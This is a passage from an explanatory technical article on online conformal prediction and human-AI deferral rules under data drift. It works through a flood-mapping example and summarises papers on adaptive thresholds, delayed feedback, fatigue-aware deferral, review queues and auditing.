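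This version of the method counts errors as a share of all images, and not only of the relevant ones. If participants have the correct count in their range half the time, a 5% limit on harm therefore allows the model to drop it in 10% of those cases. The researchers also ran one pair of thresholds across all the participants in each version, so the guarantee covers the group but not each person in it. (The paper's other experiment, on medical diagnosis, used GPT-4o-mini in place of the person.)

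In the reverse arrangement, the model proposes a set and the person chooses from it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) proves that conformal sets often do not maximize experts' accuracy. Coverage helps a team only if the person can pick the correct label from the set.

### Bad periods inside a good average

A method that output all five labels for nine tiles out of ten, and an empty set for the tenth, would have exactly 90% coverage and be useless. The adaptive update can produce such extreme sets, and its proof depends on them to stop the threshold from moving too far. Less extreme failures can also hide in the average. If a model misses 55 of its first 900 answers and 45 of the next 100, its miss rate over the 1,000 cases is exactly 10%. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, therefore also report the worst deviation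 over any $k$ consecutive cases:

$$\mathrm{LCE}_k=\max_j\left|\alpha-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=j}^{j+k-1}e_t\right|$$

For the last 100 cases in this example, the deviation is 0.35.

Like CLU, the adaptive update responds to a change only after errors have occurred, and the step size determines how many. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 when conditions change and every correct label now scores 0.90. With a step of 0.05, the sets miss the correct label four times in a row before the threshold is high enough to include it. With a step of 0.005, they miss it 34 times.

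A larger step makes coverage fluctuate more when the data are stable. With a step of 0.05 and a 10% target, the total number of misses can never differ from its expected value by more than 20.9, however long the method runs. By chance, even a perfect fixed threshold would typically be off by about 30 misses over 10,000 independent, stable cases. To stay within 20.9, the adaptive method has to keep moving the threshold in response to chance, so coverage at any given moment is sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

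Gui and colleagues work out how much long-run control is possible without this cost. Roughly, a method can keep the number of misses within a multiple of $\sqrt{N}$ of its target on any sequence and still match ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. Any tighter limit makes coverage on stable data worse. Their algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the number of misses would otherwise break the limit.

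Shrinking the steps over time also reduces the fluctuation, but it makes the method slow to respond to a late change. If the step starts at 0.05 and decays in proportion to $t^{-0.6}$, it is about 0.0008 after 1,000 cases, and the change in the example above would then cause more than 200 misses in a row, which a limit on the long-run average would not prevent.

Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, instead use the data to adjust the step size as conditions change. They prove that the result is close to the best fixed choice over every stretch of a given length and over the whole sequence, and they tested the method on share prices and COVID-19 case counts. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) addresses another source of delay, which is that the scores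 from old cases come from predictions that may no longer fit the current data. Its method revises those predictions. Both methods should shorten the bad period after a change but cannot remove it, because they too adjust only after the change has affected the results.

### Coverage for particular groups

An average over cases can hide poor coverage for one kind of case. If 90% of tiles show farmland and 10% show towns, 94% coverage on farmland and 54% on towns average to 90%. The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each group. In the adaptive version, $N$ counts only the cases in that group, so the guarantee for towns needs ten times as many tiles to be equally strong.

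Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, identify two more problems in medicine. The system may need sensitive information to assign a patient to a group, and protecting the hardest group can enlarge the prediction sets for everyone. Their alternative, which groups cases at random, reduced the differences in coverage between groups without producing larger sets than existing methods. However, it has only the standard guarantee, which drift can break. There is also a limit to how fine the groups can be. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a paper on predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, notes that no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of case without further assumptions.

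Tiles with only one label in the prediction set matter most to the flood analyst, because she would naturally add those labels to the map unchecked and open only the other tiles. Suppose 700 of 1,000 sets contain one label, and 602 of those labels are correct. If 298 of the other 300 sets contain the correct label, overall coverage is 90%, but the labels she doesn't check are only 86% accurate. Standard guarantees for groups may not help with these tiles. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves one for online prediction, but it excludes groups that depend on the prediction, such as those defined by set size. She would have to audit the single-label tiles and track their accuracy directly.

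### When the correct answer is late or missing

Every update so far requires the correct answer before the next case. El Halabi and Brandt study what happens when the answer arrives $\tau$ cases late. The method then behaves like $\tau$ adaptive methods that take turns, each learning from only one case in $\tau$. With a step of 0.05 and a 10% target, the bound on the gap between the average error and the target after 1,000 cases is about 0.019 without extra delay but 0.57 with a delay of 30, which is too loose to be useful.

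In their simulations, how long old errors remained informative mattered most. When each error resembled the previous one, the effect of a delay depended mainly on its length relative to the time the resemblance took to fade. Large steps worked best when the delay was short compared with that time. Once the delay was about as long as that time, small steps were usually better, because the old errors contained little information about the next case. The pattern was weaker when only the size of the errors was predictable.

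Many cases are never checked, so the team never learns the correct answer. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers teams that learn the correct answer only when the prediction set contained it. This would fit an analyst who either picks a label from the set or reports that none of its labels is correct.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) assume even less in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. For each case, their method either outputs a set and gets no feedback on it, or asks a person for the correct answer and outputs nothing. It asks at random, at a fixed rate. Each answer shows how every possible threshold would have done on that case, and the method weights these results by the inverse of the probability of asking.

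If the method asks about a share $N^{-1/3}$ of $N$ cases and chooses among $m$ thresholds, its expected coverage is at least

$$\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln m}+1}{N^{1/3}}$$

where the team chooses $\beta$, and a case passed to the person counts as a miss. With 8,000 cases and 32 thresholds, the method asks about 5% of them, and coverage could be 24 points below $\beta$. With a million cases, it asks about 1%, and the shortfall is at most 5 points.

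Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on prompts that people or software had rewritten to get past safeguards. When given the correct class for about 5% of the prompts, the method needed somewhat larger sets than adaptive conformal inference did with the correct class for every prompt, but the researchers found the difference surprisingly small. The sets were still large in absolute terms, averaging three of the 14 classes in one configuration, with 72% coverage.

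Their guarantee also assumes that the sequence of cases does not depend on the method's output. A person who changes her proposals in response to the model's sets would violate this assumption. The proof for the basic adaptive update does not need it.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates the sets without any new answers, using the model's own labels for the new cases. In tests, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the sets larger. The guarantee holds only if the appearance of each class has changed by a limited amount, so it does not apply when the definition of "water" changes.

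The flood team's easiest option is probably to run the adaptive update on its random audit. The bound then applies to the audited tiles, which represent the rest. But at 40 audits per batch, auditing 1,000 tiles takes 25 batches. The analyst should also label these tiles before she sees the prediction set. If anchoring on the set hid 30% of the misses, the update would still bring the recorded miss rate to 10%, but the true rate would be about 14%.

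## Deciding who handles each case as the data change

A prediction set still leaves someone to choose the answer. In delegation, the deferral rule from the first section decides who does. If all errors cost the same, it passes case $x$ to the person when

$$P(h=y\mid x)>\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

where $h$ is the person's answer and $y$ is the correct one. The left side is her chance of being right, and the right side is the chance that the most probable label is correct. The software has to estimate both, usually from her past record and the model's confidence, and drift can make either estimate wrong.

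### Two estimates that can go out of date

Suppose the flood model assigns 90% confidence to its labels for 1,000 tiles, and the analyst would label 80% of them correctly. The rule leaves all of them with the model. If drift has lowered the model's accuracy on these tiles to 70%, it makes 300 errors, 100 more than the analyst would have made.

Recalibrating the model's confidence to 70% would send the 1,000 tiles to the human reviewer, whose accuracy was previously 80%. This helps only if she is still more accurate than the model. If the haze that lowered the model's accuracy has also lowered hers to 65%, she will make 350 errors, 50 more than the model would. Reviewing the tiles would also take her more than eight hours at half a minute per tile.

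A person's accuracy can also change while the data stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore make the left side of the rule depend on time. A standard learned rule is a network with one score for each label and one for "defer", and it hands a case to the person when the "defer" score is highest. Mou and colleagues tried a separate "defer" score for each position in a work session. They also tried a recurrent network, which stores information about earlier cases and whether the person got them right.

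They tested both on small photographs, with simulated annotators whose accuracy followed that of three real people. For the annotator whose accuracy fell sharply after the 30th of 50 images, the team's accuracy was 90.4% with a standard rule and 93.7% with the recurrent one. For the other two annotators, the gains were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the real annotators' answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

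Most of the improvement came from learning the usual timing of the decline. The recurrent version reached 93.3% even without feedback on the person's answers. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the pattern, adding 0.58 points when their accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. The time-aware rules also did clearly better in a test on chest X-rays, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make differences between the methods easier to see. They also kept the task fixed, so the experiments do not cover the harder case where the model and the person drift at the same time.

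### How finely the rule must know the person

Even without drift, the analyst's overall accuracy is not enough to decide which tiles she should handle. Suppose half the tiles show towns and half show farmland, and the model is right 80% of the time on both. The analyst is right on 95% of town tiles and 60% of farmland tiles, or 77.5% overall. If the software uses only her overall accuracy, it will leave every tile to the model, and the team will be right 80% of the time. If it uses her accuracy on each type of tile, it will send her the towns and raise the team's accuracy to 87.5%.

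Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the software sorts cases into groups and correctly estimates the person's accuracy in each. Its decisions are then the best possible if and only if no group mixes cases that she should take with cases that the model should keep. The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated and ties are negligible. The groups need not be any finer. If she is right on 50% of irrigated fields and 70% of dry ones, the software can put all farmland in one group, because the model is more accurate on both, at 80%.

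Drift can make the same groups too coarse. If the model's accuracy on farmland falls to 65%, she should now take the dry fields and leave the irrigated ones to the model. Software that uses only her 60% average for farmland will leave both to the model, even if it has recalibrated the model perfectly.

Most learned rules estimate the person's accuracy from the input alone. The theorem gives a reason to add the model's output, which the software has already computed, and Nalisnick and colleagues recommend doing so. Without that output, the groups have to reproduce the model's own distinctions as well as separate the cases the person should take.

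As the person's expertise becomes more specific, the software needs more of her knowledge to decide which cases to send her, and in the limit it could do her job. The problem is worse when she uses information the software lacks. Suppose the model is right on 85% of a set of similar-looking tiles. For half of them, the analyst has a report from a crew on the ground and is right 98% of the time. For the others, she is right 62% of the time. Her average is 80%, so software without access to the reports leaves every tile to the model, and accuracy is 85%. An ideal rule would send her only the tiles with reports and reach 91.5%.

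More data of the same kind will not recover those 6.5 points. The loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the analyst or the model is more accurate, for instance if the model were right 99% of the time. The flood team could record whether a crew has reported on each tile and give that to the software, or let the analyst claim tiles herself. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that combining the person's and the model's answers is more natural when the person has much information that the model lacks. Their results on delegation are purely mathematical and assume fixed calibration, so they show what a good rule requires but not how often rules used in practice fall short.

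### Learned deferral or simple rejection

A learned rule needs examples of the person's past answers, and it is only as current as those examples. Both of the rule's estimates are guesses on a kind of case absent from the training data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) listed changing environments and limits on people's capacity among the problems that learned deferral had not solved.

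Rejection is simpler because it depends only on the model and needs no record of the person's answers, but it doesn't account for whether she would do better. In ambiguity rejection, the model hands over cases that could plausibly have either label, and in novelty rejection it hands over cases unlike its training data. In the earlier examples, ambiguity rejection would send the flood analyst the cloudy tiles, and novelty rejection would send her the mangrove swamps, where she can help more.

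Rejecting unfamiliar cases therefore relies on the assumption that people adapt better than models. That assumption is often reasonable, but it fails in the example where haze lowers the analyst's accuracy to 65%. Rejection also doesn't address concept drift when the inputs look normal.

### Switching policy on unfamiliar cases

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that when the data change, uncertainty about unfamiliar cases should guide a team's choice of policy. Pearson (2024) described the paper's two methods in an earlier thesis of the same title and tested them on fraud detection.

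One method adjusts the estimates in a learned rule. It gives each case a density score $d$ between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 when the case is unlike the training data. The software multiplies the model's raw scores by $d$, so with two labels its confidence moves towards 50% on unfamiliar cases. The estimate of an expert's accuracy moves towards that expert's average $\bar p$ instead:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\hat p_{\text{adjusted}})=d\,\mathrm{logit}(\hat p)+(1-d)\,\mathrm{logit}(\bar p)$$

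Suppose the model has 90% confidence in an application, and the rule estimates that an expert who is right 80% of the time on average has a 60% chance of being right on this one. If the application is familiar ($d=1$), the model handles it. If $d=0.1$, the model's confidence falls to 55% and the expert's estimated chance of being right rises to 78%, so the expert handles it.

The other method switches to a different policy for unfamiliar cases. It identifies them with density-based conformal prediction, which returns an empty set when a case looks too unlike past examples of every label. It sends those cases to the available expert with the best average record and uses learned deferral to assign the rest. Both methods assume that an expert's average accuracy carries over to unfamiliar cases, and a team would need to check that assumption.

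Pearson used a synthetic dataset of a million bank-account applications over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. A separate model flagged about 29,000 applications from the fourth to the eighth month as suspicious, and 12% of these were fraudulent. The deferral systems were trained on the flagged cases from the first three of those months, validated and calibrated on the seventh month, and tested on the eighth. Pearson made random changes to 20% of the test cases to imitate drift. One to five simulated experts worked at a time and received 10–50% of the cases.

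Missing a fraud costs a bank more than rejecting an honest customer. Pearson set the cost of a false alarm at 0.056 times that of a missed fraud and weighted the training cases accordingly, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 18 false alarms. These costs can change who should decide a case. If an application has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, approving it has an expected cost of 0.10, and rejecting it costs 0.9 × 0.056, or about 0.05. If the model decides, it should therefore reject the application, even though the applicant is probably honest. An expert who misses 20% of frauds and wrongly rejects 10% of honest applicants would have an expected cost of only 0.025, so the application should go to the expert.

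The experts' time was limited too. For each batch, the software chose the assignment with the highest total estimated chance of being right:

$$\max_A\sum_i\sum_a \hat P(\text{correct}\mid x_i,a)\,A_{ia}$$

Here $A_{ia}$ is 1 if decision-maker $a$ gets case $i$ and 0 otherwise. Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each expert must receive a fixed number of cases, such as ten per batch, even when the model would do better on them. A team could set a maximum instead.

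The table gives the cost per 100 applications (lower is better) when five experts took 40% of the cases. The methods were trained on cases that each came with one past answer from an expert.

| Changes to the test cases | Switching | Density-adjusted | Learned deferral | Rejection | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categorical features only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
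| All features, low noise | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| All features, medium noise | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| All features, high noise | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

With high noise, switching had an 18% lower cost than learned deferral. When only numerical features changed, the differences between the three best methods were well within the margin of error. Switching did better with high noise than with low noise, probably because badly distorted applications are easier to recognise.

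In a wider set of 500 scenarios, learned deferral beat rejection about 94% of the time when the changes were mild and experts took 40% or 50% of the cases, although the low-noise row in the table is an exception. Rejection did better about 78% of the time with medium or high noise. Learned deferral is therefore the better choice while the data stay familiar, but rejection is better once many cases are recognisably unfamiliar.

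Random noise is an easy kind of drift for these methods because it makes cases look unusual. Fraudsters who learn to resemble ordinary customers would submit familiar-looking applications, which would get a high density score. The simulated experts also did better than the model on the altered cases, so the experiment's design favored handing those cases to people. Simulated experts are common in this field because data on real ones are scarce. For example, *FiFAR* (2023), another fraud dataset, contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts.

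### When drift sends people more than they can handle

Suppose the flood analyst receives 3,000 tiles a day, and 20% fall below her cut-off. Those 600 tiles take her five hours. Haze then raises the share to 50%, or 1,500 tiles, but she can open only 960 in an eight-hour day. The backlog grows by 540 tiles a day and reaches 2,700 after five days. A new tile then waits almost three days, and the flood may have moved by the time she opens it.

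A fixed cut-off causes this because it takes no account of the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study the problem on social platforms, where the imbalance is extreme. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Under their rule, a post of type $k$ joins the queue only if

$$\beta\, r_k\,\ell_k > Q_k$$

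where $r_k$ is the expected harm per period if the software decides alone, $\ell_k$ is how long the post stays in view, $Q_k$ is the number of similar posts already waiting, and $\beta$ is a weight that the platform chooses. The longer the queue, the more a review has to be worth. When a reviewer is free, the software picks from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

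A proof shows that the average loss from relying only on the software or only on reviewers can grow in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view, while the loss under the proposed rule for combining them grows with the square root of that time. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right, so it overstates the benefit of review when reviewers are tired and make mistakes.

The flood team can apply the same idea by ranking tiles according to how much the analyst is likely to improve them. Suppose one day's queue has 1,500 tiles in three groups of 500.

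| Tiles | Model's accuracy | Analyst's accuracy | Errors avoided per 100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by cloud | 50% | 52% | 2 |
| Mangrove swamp | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| In shadow | 75% | 85% | 10 |

If the reviewer starts with the tiles on which the model is least confident, she spends half her day on cloudy tiles, and her 960 reviews prevent 148 errors. They prevent 196 if she starts with the mangrove tiles and then moves to the shadowed ones. Where some errors do more harm than others, or some tiles are harder to review, the team should rank tiles by the harm avoided per minute of review.

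Her accuracy may also fall as she works. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) treats each deferred case as adding to the person's workload, which changes her accuracy on later ones. In one of the paper's example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, her accuracy rises to nearly 100% after five cases, then falls to 85% after about 38 and 73% after 60. A model that is right 80% of the time would be more accurate than her after about 44 cases, so it makes sense to give her the cases where she adds most early on. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to do this within upper and lower limits on the number of deferrals. It did better than earlier methods on four image datasets, but the people were simulated and did not recover from fatigue during a session.

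Some tiles will still go unreviewed, and the team should decide beforehand what happens to them. The worst option is to add the model's label to the map as if someone had approved it. The team can instead leave the tile blank or mark it "unreviewed". If it must choose a label, it should choose the one with the lower expected loss, calculated from the accuracy found in recent audits instead of the model's confidence. A bank can hold an application until an expert is free. Every deferred case needs a time limit after which the fallback applies, because otherwise it could wait indefinitely. If the backlog keeps growing, the team needs more reviewers or fewer incoming cases, since a better ranking only changes the order in which cases are reviewed.

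### Checking a deferral system in use

Deferral creates a selective labels problem for the analyst too, because the team sees her accuracy only on the cases she receives. If the software stops sending her mangrove tiles after she has a bad week, the team will never find out that she has improved. Mou and colleagues point out this problem and suggest occasionally deferring a case just to get feedback.

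*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that either labels each case itself or defers to an expert, where the available experts can change from case to case. The method receives feedback only on whether the label or expert it chose was right. It usually makes the choice that looks best, but with a small probability it explores by picking at random among the labels and available experts. Under the paper's assumptions, its total excess loss over $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The bound on average excess loss per case therefore halves only when the number of cases grows eightfold, so this guarantee alone is not a reason to expect quick adaptation.

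Lykouris and Weng keep a separate priority queue, holding at most one post at a time, for posts whose labels would most improve the software. If a team short of reviewers dropped these checks first, it would lose the information it needs to set priorities.

For the flood team, three checks cover most of what can go wrong:

1. **Compare both sides on the same random tiles.** The software picks 200 tiles from the whole stream, whatever the deferral rule would do with them, and the analyst labels each before seeing the model's answer. Her label cannot serve as the truth here, because she is also being tested, so a second reviewer or a field survey settles the disagreements. With two labels, exactly one side is right in each. If the model is right 70% of the time, the analyst 80%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 76 tiles. She will be right on 48 of these and the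 model on 28, a difference of 10 points over the whole sample, with a standard error of about 4. The team should repeat the comparison within the groups that the deferral rule uses.

2. **Watch the workload.** The team should track how many tiles the software defers each day, how long they wait, and how many reach their time limit. It should also compare the analyst's accuracy early and late in a shift. In one image-labelling dataset, Mou and colleagues found nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy still fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

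3. **Audit the tiles that the model keeps.** The random audit of high-confidence tiles already does part of this, but the sample has to include every tile that the rule leaves with the model, at whatever confidence. If the software wrongly concludes that the analyst has become unreliable, it will keep more tiles, her queue will shrink and the system will look more efficient. The extra errors will show up only in this audit.
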